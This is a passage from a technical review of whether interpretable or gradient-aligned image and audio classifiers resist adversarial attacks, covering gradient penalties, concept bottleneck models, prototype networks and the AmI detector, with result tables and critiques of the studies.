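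Their experiments also included a clear case of gradient masking. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first one. The resulting network is extremely confident, so $p$ is close to 1 and the loss gradient, which contains the factor $1-p$, almost vanishes. On two of the three datasets, FGSM therefore left most images unchanged, and the distilled network looked robust. But examples made for other networks fooled it at least as often as they fooled an undefended one. A small loss gradient can therefore mean either robustness or overconfidence, and a stronger attack is needed to distinguish them.

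Ross and Doshi-Velez also asked 11 people whether the successful attacks made sense. Each participant saw 30 altered digits without the original labels and gave the two most plausible answers for each. The attacks had pushed every digit towards a chosen wrong label, the target.

| Participants' judgement | Standard network | Distilled network | Network with gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST: target seemed most plausible | 2.0% | 0.0% | 16.4% |
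| MNIST: mistake reasonable | 26.0% | 23.5% | 41.8% |
| House numbers: target seemed most plausible | 40.0% | 1.7% | 46.3% |
| House numbers: mistake reasonable | 63.3% | 25.4% | 81.5% |

A mistake counted as reasonable if the participant gave the target as either answer or could not recognise any digit. Fooling the penalised network seems to have required changes that people could see, and some participants called the digits altered to fool it convincing. But with so few participants, the differences from the standard network did not reach the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07 and 0.08). The study also did not include adversarially trained networks.

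For years, penalizing the input gradient seemed to work much worse than adversarial training on large datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, traced much of the problem to ReLU units. Their slope jumps at zero, so gradient descent can't reliably reduce a penalty on the network's gradient. The researchers trained ImageNet classifiers on clean images only, with a penalty on $\|\nabla_x L\|_1$, and attacked them with AutoAttack at 4/255.

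| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 with ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet50 with GELU, a smooth alternative | Gradient penalty | 60.3% | 30.0% |
| ResNet50 with GELU | Adversarial | 59.3% | 32.6% |
| Swin transformer | Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 51.6% |
| Swin transformer | Adversarial | 77.2% | 56.1% |

Training the transformer with the penalty gave 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training and took 63% as long per batch. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain this robustness, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients, and doubling the number of steps in the others made almost no difference. The penalised network was also 63.6% accurate on adversarial examples generated on the adversarially trained network, but only 54% accurate under PGD on its own gradients. If its gradients were useless to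 an attacker, the examples from the other network should have reduced its accuracy more than PGD did.

The penalty also made the gradients clear. The correlation between the brightness of the saliency map and the strength of the edges in the photograph was −0.45 in a standard transformer and +0.56 in both the penalised and the adversarially trained ones. Nothing in the penalty refers to edges or to anything else a person might look for, so here robustness and clarity both came from making the gradient small. Robustness and clear gradients also appear together in networks trained by other means. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found recognisable gradients under randomized smoothing, a defence that averages a classifier's answers over noisy copies of the image.

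### Matching the gradient to a picture

To find out whether the pattern matters as well as the size, researchers have to train for the pattern directly. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, did so with a method they call Interpretation Regularization. For each training image they prepared a target map $I(x)$, then minimised

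$$L(\theta, x, y) - \lambda_d \cos\big(\nabla_x f_y(x),\, I(x)\big) + \lambda_m \|\nabla_x f_y(x)\|_2$$

where $f_y$ is the score of the correct class. The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target map, and the last term keeps the gradient small. The best target maps came from applying SmoothGrad to an adversarially trained network, so this was an experiment and never a practical defence. For comparison, Noack and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the target maps, which removes the picture but leaves the penalty on size in place.

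| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean | ℓ2 80/255 | ℓ∞ 4/255 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 11.8% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Shuffled target maps | 85.7% | 58.2% | 29.2% | 1.9% |
| SmoothGrad maps from an ordinary network | 84.4% | 53.8% | 28.0% | 1.8% |
| Plain gradients from a robust network | 85.4% | 62.5% | 39.9% | 8.2% |
| SmoothGrad maps from a robust network | 85.7% | 63.7% | 46.6% | 14.3% |
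| Adversarial, ℓ2 80/255 | 90.3% | 75.1% | 59.4% | 25.4% |

The shuffled maps gave almost nine-tenths of the best maps' improvement against the ℓ2 attack, about six-tenths at 4/255, and hardly any at 8/255. The smaller gradient therefore accounted for most of the improvement against the easier attacks, and the content of the maps mattered most against the hardest one. On MNIST, Noack and colleagues shuffled a growing share of the pixels and found that robustness fell even as the gradients became smaller, so gradient size cannot be the whole explanation.

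It is less certain whether readability explains the rest. Shuffling a robust network's map also destroys information about which pixels have little effect on that network's output, which could help a student network whether or not a person can read it. Maps from an ordinary network did no better than shuffled ones. Noack and colleagues argue that SmoothGrad maps worked better than plain gradients because they are more readable, but SmoothGrad also averages the gradient over 50 nearby points, which gives the student more information about how the robust network behaves around each image. The figures may be too high because the evaluation used only PGD with 40 steps.

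Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, removed the robust teacher. Their training uses no altered images and no penalty on the gradient's size. For every class $c$, it rewards the gradient of that class's score for pointing in a target direction $g(x, c)$:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda \sum_c \Big[1 - \cos\big(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g(x, c)\big)\Big]$$

The simplest target is the difference between the image and one arbitrary training picture of class $c$. A better one comes from a diffusion model, which can estimate how to change an image to make it a more typical picture of a horse, and how to change it to make it a more typical picture regardless of what it shows. Subtracting the second estimate from the first leaves the changes that would make the image specifically more horse-like.

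Ganz and colleagues tested their networks with AutoAttack. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean | ℓ2 0.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Towards one picture per class | 79.5% | 46.6% | 13.5% |
| Towards the diffusion model's direction | 78.6% | 55.4% | 24.0% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.8% | 60.8% | 19.6% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.5% | 56.6% | 37.6% |

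Giving more weight to the alignment term made the gradients more recognisable and the network more robust. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, training with the diffusion targets gave 66.0% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack, compared with 46.3% for the better of two adversarially trained networks. The method did less well on Tiny ImageNet, with 25.2% accuracy under the ℓ2 attack and 5.5% under the ℓ∞ attack.

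This is the best evidence that training for recognisable gradients can produce robustness, but it doesn't show that the gradient's pattern has an effect independent of its size. In the earlier example, where every natural image lies along the direction (2, 1), the gradients (3, −1) and (2, 1) give each image the same score, but their lengths are 3.16 and 2.24. Training that corrects only the gradient's direction therefore also shortens it if the classifier's scores stay the same. This may well have happened in Ganz and colleagues' networks.

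The success of the crudest target suggests the same thing. A single arbitrary picture of a horse gives little information about how to turn a particular dog into a horse, yet using it as the target gave most of the ℓ2 robustness. Such a target does provide a coarse direction that changes only gradually from one image to the next, and this may be what makes the network robust. Training with a shuffled target like Noack and colleagues' would help to settle the question.

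In a related defence, Chan and colleagues (2020) trained networks so that their gradients contained enough information to reconstruct a natural image, and reported 15.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Croce and Hein (2020) reduced this to 0.26% with AutoAttack, which they introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. In the same tests, the robust accuracy of a defence by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which keeps the gradient steady by flattening the curvature of the loss, fell only from 41.4% to 38.5%. This suggests that steady gradients matter more for robustness than gradients that resemble an image, although Noack and colleagues doubted whether Chan's training had produced readable gradients.

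### Keeping the explanation stable

Another approach is to train a network so that its explanations do not change under attack. The theorem behind it, from Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, takes only a little arithmetic. Suppose a network gives a photograph a score of 5 for "dog" and 1 for "cat". To change the label to "cat", an attacker has to close a gap of 4, by lowering one score, raising the other, or both. Now take an explanation method whose map for each class adds up to that class's score, as Integrated Gradients does with a suitable baseline. If the scores move by 4 in total, the pixel values in the two maps must also change by at least 4 in total. In general, with $I(x, c)$ for the map of class $c$, $y$ for the original label and $t$ for the new one,

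$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\|I(x,y)-I(x',y)\|_1 + \|I(x,t)-I(x',t)\|_1\Big) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_y(x)-f_t(x)\big)$$

An attacker can leave the dog map unchanged to try to hide the attack, but must then change the cat map more. So if no perturbation within the budget can change the two maps as much as a successful attack requires, no attack within the budget can succeed.

The theorem holds whether or not anyone can read the maps. It would hold even for a useless method that spread each score evenly over all the pixels. "Interpretability" here means that the maps are stable, and since they add up to the scores, keeping the maps stable is a way to keep the scores stable.

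In the resulting defence, Boopathy and colleagues penalise the change that a worst-case perturbation causes in class activation maps, which show how strongly each region of the last convolutional layer supports a class. One version searches for the perturbation that changes the maps most, and the other uses the perturbation that raises the loss most. Because both versions search for a worst case during training, they are closely related to adversarial training and offer no way to get robustness from clean images.

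On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two versions kept 27.0% and 29.0% accuracy under 200 steps of PGD, against 17.0% for adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network was weak, since Mądry and colleagues' method keeps about 44% at the same budget even under AutoAttack. On MNIST, with a training budget of 0.3, the better version was slightly behind adversarial training at 0.3 but far ahead at 0.35, where it kept 55.5% accuracy against 1.0%. Penalising changes in only the correct class's map gave 12.5% accuracy at 0.3, as expected from the theorem, because the attacker could then change the other map freely.

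Boopathy and colleagues checked for gradient masking. Accuracy fell as they raised the attack's budget or number of steps, as it should if the gradients are useful to the attacker. This is reassuring, but the tests used only 200 images, and PGD is an unreliable test of new defences. When Croce and Hein attacked 49 models, 13 had robust accuracy more than 10 points below the published figure.

### Explanations that guide training

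Recent defences use an explanation to choose what the network should ignore. In 2025, Wang and colleagues published a version guided by Grad-CAM, and Wang, Nayyem and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability-Guided Defense*, replaced it with LIME:

1. Train an ordinary network and explain its predictions with LIME.
2. Flag features as spurious if a reference network does not support their importance, if the score is very sensitive to them, or if their importance varies a lot between altered copies.
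3. Mask the flagged features in the training images, penalise the network's gradient on them, and add FGSM examples to the training.
4. Retrain the network, and repeat from the explanation step.

On CIFAR-10, the refined ResNet-18 kept 71.4% accuracy under PGD with a budget of 0.01, about a third of the usual budget, compared with 44.1% for the baseline. The training also includes a gradient penalty and adversarial examples, each of which improves robustness without LIME, so the comparison does not show what the explanations contributed.

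Some of the results suggest that the network learned to resist FGSM in particular. On photographs with artificial fog, its accuracy under FGSM stayed between 57% and 58% as the budget rose from 0.01 to 0.03, while its accuracy under PGD fell from 34.3% to 2.0%. An attack that does no better with three times the budget is a typical sign of gradient masking. The refined network did much better on most other kinds of corruption, but Wang and colleagues tested it only with FGSM and PGD.

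They also derive a formula for the minimum perturbation an attacker would need. The derivation assumes that the network's sensitivity to each flagged feature is small, then treats it as zero. But an attacker can still change those features, and many small effects can add up, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' linear explanation. The formula therefore doesn't guarantee that a smaller perturbation will fail.

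### Clear maps on fragile networks

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tested the idea directly by training an ImageNet transformer so that the gradient of a likely class's score lined up with the edges in the photograph, without penalizing the gradient's size. The network reached 35.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved, and 76.8% on clean images. The effect is substantial, since the standard network scored 0% under attack, and they take this as evidence that perceptual similarity directly causes robustness.

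But this network was much less robust than either robust network, even though its saliency maps followed edges more closely, with a correlation of 0.61 against 0.56. They also tried aligning the displayed saliency map, which shows only the size of the gradient at each pixel. The maps came to match the edges, but the network did not become robust. Its gradient changed sign from pixel to pixel, which was not visible in the maps because they used absolute values.

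That failure is hard to reconcile with the claim that clear saliency maps make a model robust. Greater robustness does not always make gradients clearer either. When Srinivas and colleagues trained networks to be excessively robust, the gradients became less recognisable again.

A gradient map also describes the gradient at only one point, while an attacker can move the image anywhere within the perturbation budget. On clean images, the transformer trained with the gradient penalty and the adversarially trained one had gradients of the same average length. Along the path of an attack, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network, which probably explains most of why it was still less robust.

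The most likely explanation is that small, steady gradients cause most of the robustness and much of the clarity. Training the signed gradient towards recognisable patterns does help, and Ganz and colleagues' results held up under a serious attack. It is unclear how much of that help comes from the pattern itself, because none of these experiments varied the pattern while holding the gradient's size and steadiness fixed.

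## Whether models interpretable by design resist attack

A deep network with clear gradients is still hard to understand, so some researchers build models that a person can follow directly. The simplest is a linear model, whose weights fully explain its predictions but do not make it hard to fool.

Two linear models can be equally easy for a person to read, yet one can be much easier to fool. For example, two models with 100 inputs might both give an example a score of 1 and change their answer if the score falls below 0. The first has a weight of 2 on a single input and ignores the rest, while the second has a weight of 0.2 on every input. If an attacker lowers every input by ε, the first model's score falls by 2ε and the second's by 20ε, so fooling the first takes a change of 0.5, but 0.05 is enough for the second. The attacker can also see from the weights which way to move each input,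 as in Goodfellow and colleagues' attack on a linear model for handwritten 3s and 7s.

A decision tree asks a short series of questions, such as whether an input is above 0.5. Tiny changes can't add up across thousands of inputs as they do in a linear model, because the answer depends only on the inputs the questions test. But if the input in that example is 0.501, lowering it by 0.002 sends the example down another branch. If PGD failed against the tree, that would only be gradient masking, since an attacker can find such changes by reading the thresholds.

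Linear models and single trees classify photographs poorly, so researchers combine readable parts with deep networks. In a concept bottleneck model, a deep network $g$ scores an image on concepts that people have named, such as "curved beak", and a simple model $h$, often linear, computes the label from those scores. A person can read $h$, but $g$ is an ordinary network, and an attacker can change its input pixels.

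### Whether concepts filter out an attack

Rasheed, Abdelhamid and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Conceptual Bottlenecks on Adversarial Robustness*, argued that the bottleneck removes irrelevant variation, including the attacker's. They measured vulnerability by the length of the input gradient, which the chain rule splits into two factors:

$$\nabla_x h(g(x)) = \nabla_x g(x)\,\nabla_c h(c)$$

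Here $c$ is the list of concept scores. They expected the product to be smaller than a standard network's gradient because $g$ passes on only what matters for the label. This reasoning is circular. Any network can be split at a hidden layer in the same way, and passing on fewer numbers does not make a gradient small. For example, a standard two-class classifier reduces a photograph to one score and is still vulnerable to attack.

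*Interpretable but Fragile?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that concept bottleneck models kept higher accuracy than standard networks under weak to moderate attacks, using PGD and two other methods. The advantage was clearest with sequential training, which trains the concept network first and then fits the label model to its output. Joint training, the usual alternative, trains both parts together.

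### Seven concepts for film music

*Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer, 2025) tested the same idea on music, with a better control. The models take ten seconds of a film soundtrack and predict experts' ratings of eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness. The interpretable model first predicts musicians' ratings of seven concepts: melodiousness, articulation, rhythmic complexity, rhythmic stability, tonal stability, dissonance and how major (as opposed to minor) the music sounds. A linear layer then predicts the emotion ratings from these concepts.

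The control has the same architecture, including the layer of seven units, but its training doesn't tie those units to the concepts. A third model predicts emotions directly, without the seven-unit layer. Hoedt and colleagues also made adversarially trained versions of the control and the direct model, and trained every model ten times from different random starts.

| Model | Correlation with experts' ratings, clean music |
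|---|---|
| Direct | 0.73 |
| Direct, adversarially trained | 0.67 |
| Control with seven unnamed units | 0.70 |
| Control, adversarially trained | 0.66 |
| Seven named concepts | 0.67 |

On clean music, every model had an average error of 0.10 or 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under attack, the errors of the direct model and the control rose most and varied most between runs. The concept model's error rose much less, about as much as those of the adversarially trained models. Hoedt and colleagues published the increases only as box plots, but the differences between the concept model and the two ordinary models were highly significant (t = 13.0 and 12.1). The control's predictions of tension and tenderness moved much farther than the concept model's, but the models behaved more alike for anger and energy.

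The control shows that a narrow layer is not enough to make the model robust. The concept model's robustness could come from using concepts that are meaningful to people or from having more data. Its training data included 5,000 excerpts that musicians had rated for the seven concepts, whereas the control was trained only on the 360 excerpts in the soundtrack collection. Training a control on some other property of the same 5,000 excerpts would help to separate the two explanations.

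The significance test probably makes the result look more certain than it is. It seems to have counted each excerpt in each run as a separate case, 360 in all, but a tenth of the collection is only 36 different excerpts.

Hoedt and colleagues also used only one attack, a multi-step version of FGSM that starts from the unaltered music. It could change each input value by at most 0.001, but its step size was 0.002. Every step therefore pushed each value to one end of its allowed range, and smaller steps might have done more damage. The adversarially trained models were not an especially strong comparison either, since they were trained on altered music in only one of every five passes through the data. Preliminary experiments suggested that adversarial training would make the concept model more robust too, but with a larger loss of accuracy on clean music.

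### Changing the concepts and keeping the label

A doctor who uses a concept bottleneck model may rely on its predicted concepts as much as on its diagnosis. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to change the concepts without changing the label, much as Ghorbani and colleagues had changed saliency maps. In one example, the model's score for bone spurs in a knee X-ray rose sharply while its overall arthritis grade stayed the same, which could lead to treatment for a problem the patient does not have.

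The table shows how often the attack could erase a concept that the model had detected in the image. For the X-rays, whose scores are continuous, it shows how often a score changed by more than a set amount.

| Training | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Adversarial, joint | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Adversarial, concepts first | 18% | 23% | 1% |

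Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training leaves concepts more fragile because it ties them to patterns that only correlate with the label. Their adversarial training perturbs each image to make the concept scores as wrong as possible, then trains the model to score the perturbed image correctly. The version in the last row trains only the concept network during the first half of training.

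A model's labels can be robust to attack even when its concepts are not, and vice versa. When Sinha and colleagues ran an ordinary attack that did not use concept scores, it erased at most 4% of the concepts, so a test that uses only such attacks would miss the concepts' vulnerability almost entirely. *Achieving Data Efficient Neural Networks with Hybrid Concept-based Models* (2024) describes an attack that changes the label but not the predicted concepts. It runs PGD but cancels or reverses pixel changes that would push a concept across its threshold.

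An attack can change the label without changing which concepts count as present, even when the label depends only on the concepts. This is because $h$, which predicts the label from the concepts, usually receives scores rather than yes-or-no answers. If ten concepts with a weight of 1 each fall from 0.9 to 0.6, all ten still count as present, so someone who checked the list of concepts would see nothing wrong. But the total falls by 3, which can be enough to change the label.

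### Reading the attack off the weights

A readable final layer also makes it easy to work out which concepts to change. For a linear $h$, Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, gives the smallest change to the concept scores that brings a wrong class $t$ level with the right class $y$:

$$\delta = \frac{m}{\|w_t - w_y\|^2}\,(w_t - w_y)$$

Here $m$ is the difference between the two classes' scores, and $w_t$ and $w_y$ are their weights. Suppose the score for "hawk" is twice the value of "curved beak", and the score for "crane" is the value of "long legs". A photograph with a curved beak and no long legs has concept scores of (1, 0), so "hawk" leads by 2. The formula gives a change of (−0.8, 0.4), which makes the concept scores (0.2, 0.4), and both classes then score 0.4.

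The attacker still has to find a pixel perturbation that produces this change. If a perturbation can move the concept scores by at most $L$ times its length, the attacker needs one of length at least $\|\delta\|/L$. For a deep network, $L$ can be so large that this bound guarantees very little.

Sridhar also proposed a defence that penalises models when small changes to the concepts change their answers. On photographs of 15 bird species with 312 concepts, a moderate penalty raised the measured distance to a wrong answer from 0.46 to 14.3 and lowered accuracy from 72.2% to 70.2%. The paper's summary reports a distance of over 4,200 and an accuracy loss of 2.2 points, but accuracy at that distance was 61.6%.

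The larger figure cannot be a real distance. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so two lists of 312 scores can be at most $\sqrt{312} \approx 17.7$ apart. If an image were 4,200 away from a different answer, no possible list of scores could change the answer. The model would then give every photograph the same label and could not be right about 61.6% of photographs of 15 species.

### Prototypes that match the wrong thing

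A prototype network stores typical examples, or parts of them, and labels a new image according to which ones the image resembles most. This comparison serves as the explanation for the label. But the network measures resemblance in a hidden layer, where Engstrom and colleagues found that pictures can match even if they look nothing alike.

*Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* (2019) reports a PGD attack on a network with 15 prototypes of digits. For unaltered images, the closest prototype showed the right digit. After the attack, an image of a 2 was closest to a prototype of a 0. Across all the altered images, prototypes of the right digit were hardly any closer than prototypes of the nearest wrong digit.

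ProtoPNet compares parts of an image with prototypes, which are parts of training photographs. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that an attacker can make it find a prototype almost anywhere in a photograph, such as a bird's head on its stomach. An attacker who controls the training can also corrupt the prototypes. Networks of this type replace each prototype with the closest part of a training image, and *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes how to substitute unrelated images at that step, which makes the model's explanations meaningless.

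### Detecting attacks through readable neurons

Even if readable parts do not stop an attack, they might help to detect one. Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*, reasoned that a face-recognition network should identify a person from the eyes, nose and mouth, while an attack works through neurons that mean nothing to people. Their detector, AmI, works as follows:

1. Replace the nose in a photograph with other people's noses, and record which neurons change.
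2. Copy the original nose into other photographs, and record which neurons stay the same.
3. Label the neurons that appear in both lists as nose neurons, and repeat for the mouth and each eye.
4. Make a copy of the network that strengthens all these neurons and weakens the others.
5. Run each new photograph through both networks, and report an attack if they name different people.

AmI detected 94% of the adversarial examples from seven kinds of attack and raised false alarms on 9.9% of ordinary photographs. An earlier detector, which simplifies the image, detected 55% and raised false alarms on 23.3%.

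Some of Tao and colleagues' results cast doubt on their explanation. When they left out the neurons for one facial feature, detection barely changed, but false alarms rose to between 18% and 27%. When they weakened the other neurons without strengthening the readable ones, they still detected at least 71% of every kind of attack. The readable neurons seem mainly to have kept the altered network accurate on ordinary photographs, while disturbing the rest of the network exposed the attacks.

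Carlini (2019), in *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, found that AmI is not robust. The attack took no account of the detector's design. Carlini picked a wrong identity at random, made an adversarial example that the original network confidently gave that identity, and checked whether the altered network made the same mistake. He repeated this until it did, which took a median of 25 attempts. The attack always succeeded, with changes of at most 0.01 to each pixel value, so AmI's detection rate was 0%, below its false alarm rate. The attack only makes the network name some wrong person, so impersonating a particular person might be harder.

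Ma, Ye and Mehnaz (2023), in *Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI) Evaluation and Findings*, later defended AmI in part. Using the published setting for how much to strengthen neurons, they measured detection rates between 19% and 66% on the attacks they repeated. They could match the original figures only by choosing a different setting for nearly every kind of attack, and a defender would have to know which attack to expect to do the same. Another setting detected all the examples they had made by Carlini's method. But those examples had been chosen to evade the published setting, and an attacker who faced the new setting could search for examples that evade it.

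### Which design choices matter

In 2026, Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why earlier results on concept models disagreed. Rasheed and colleagues had asked whether an attack changes the label, and Sinha and colleagues had asked whether it changes the concepts. Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet50 with a concept model on generated pictures. They either made small random changes to the numbers the generator starts from or reversed some of the picture's concepts, such as wing colour. The table shows how often each model's label changed.

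| Classes | Change to the picture | Standard model | Concept model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bird species | Small, random | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| 200 bird species | Five concepts reversed | 77.7% | 80.1% |
| Ten broad classes | Five concepts reversed | 0.72% | 0.73% |
| Ten broad classes and ten similar ones | Larger, random | 9.9% | 7.4% |

Only one comparison on birds, the one with five reversed concepts, remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. When concepts are reversed, a changed label is not always a mistake, since a bird with different wings may belong to another species. When a deliberate attack replaced the random changes, the concept model was more robust to changes in the generator's starting numbers but less robust to changes in the concepts.

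The choice of classes mattered far more than the choice of model, and adding concepts did not reliably help. Zhang and colleagues reversed ten concepts in pictures of the ten broad classes. With a vocabulary of 27 concepts, the concept model was very slightly more stable than the standard one (9.29% against 9.42%), but with 36 it was less stable (3.11% against 2.65%).

How the concept network is trained seems to matter more. Sequential training gave more robust labels in one study and more robust concepts in another, although it usually makes the labels less accurate on clean images. Adversarial training aimed at the concepts protected them much better than sequential training alone.

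Robustness may also depend on whether the concepts shape the deep network at all. Zhang and colleagues added their concept layer to a network that had already been trained. Both of their models shared that network, so both probably inherited its fragile features. In the music study, the concepts influenced every layer during training, and the difference in robustness was much clearer. The two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the question. To settle it, researchers could train one concept model from the start, add the same concepts to an already trained network, and then attack the pixels of both.
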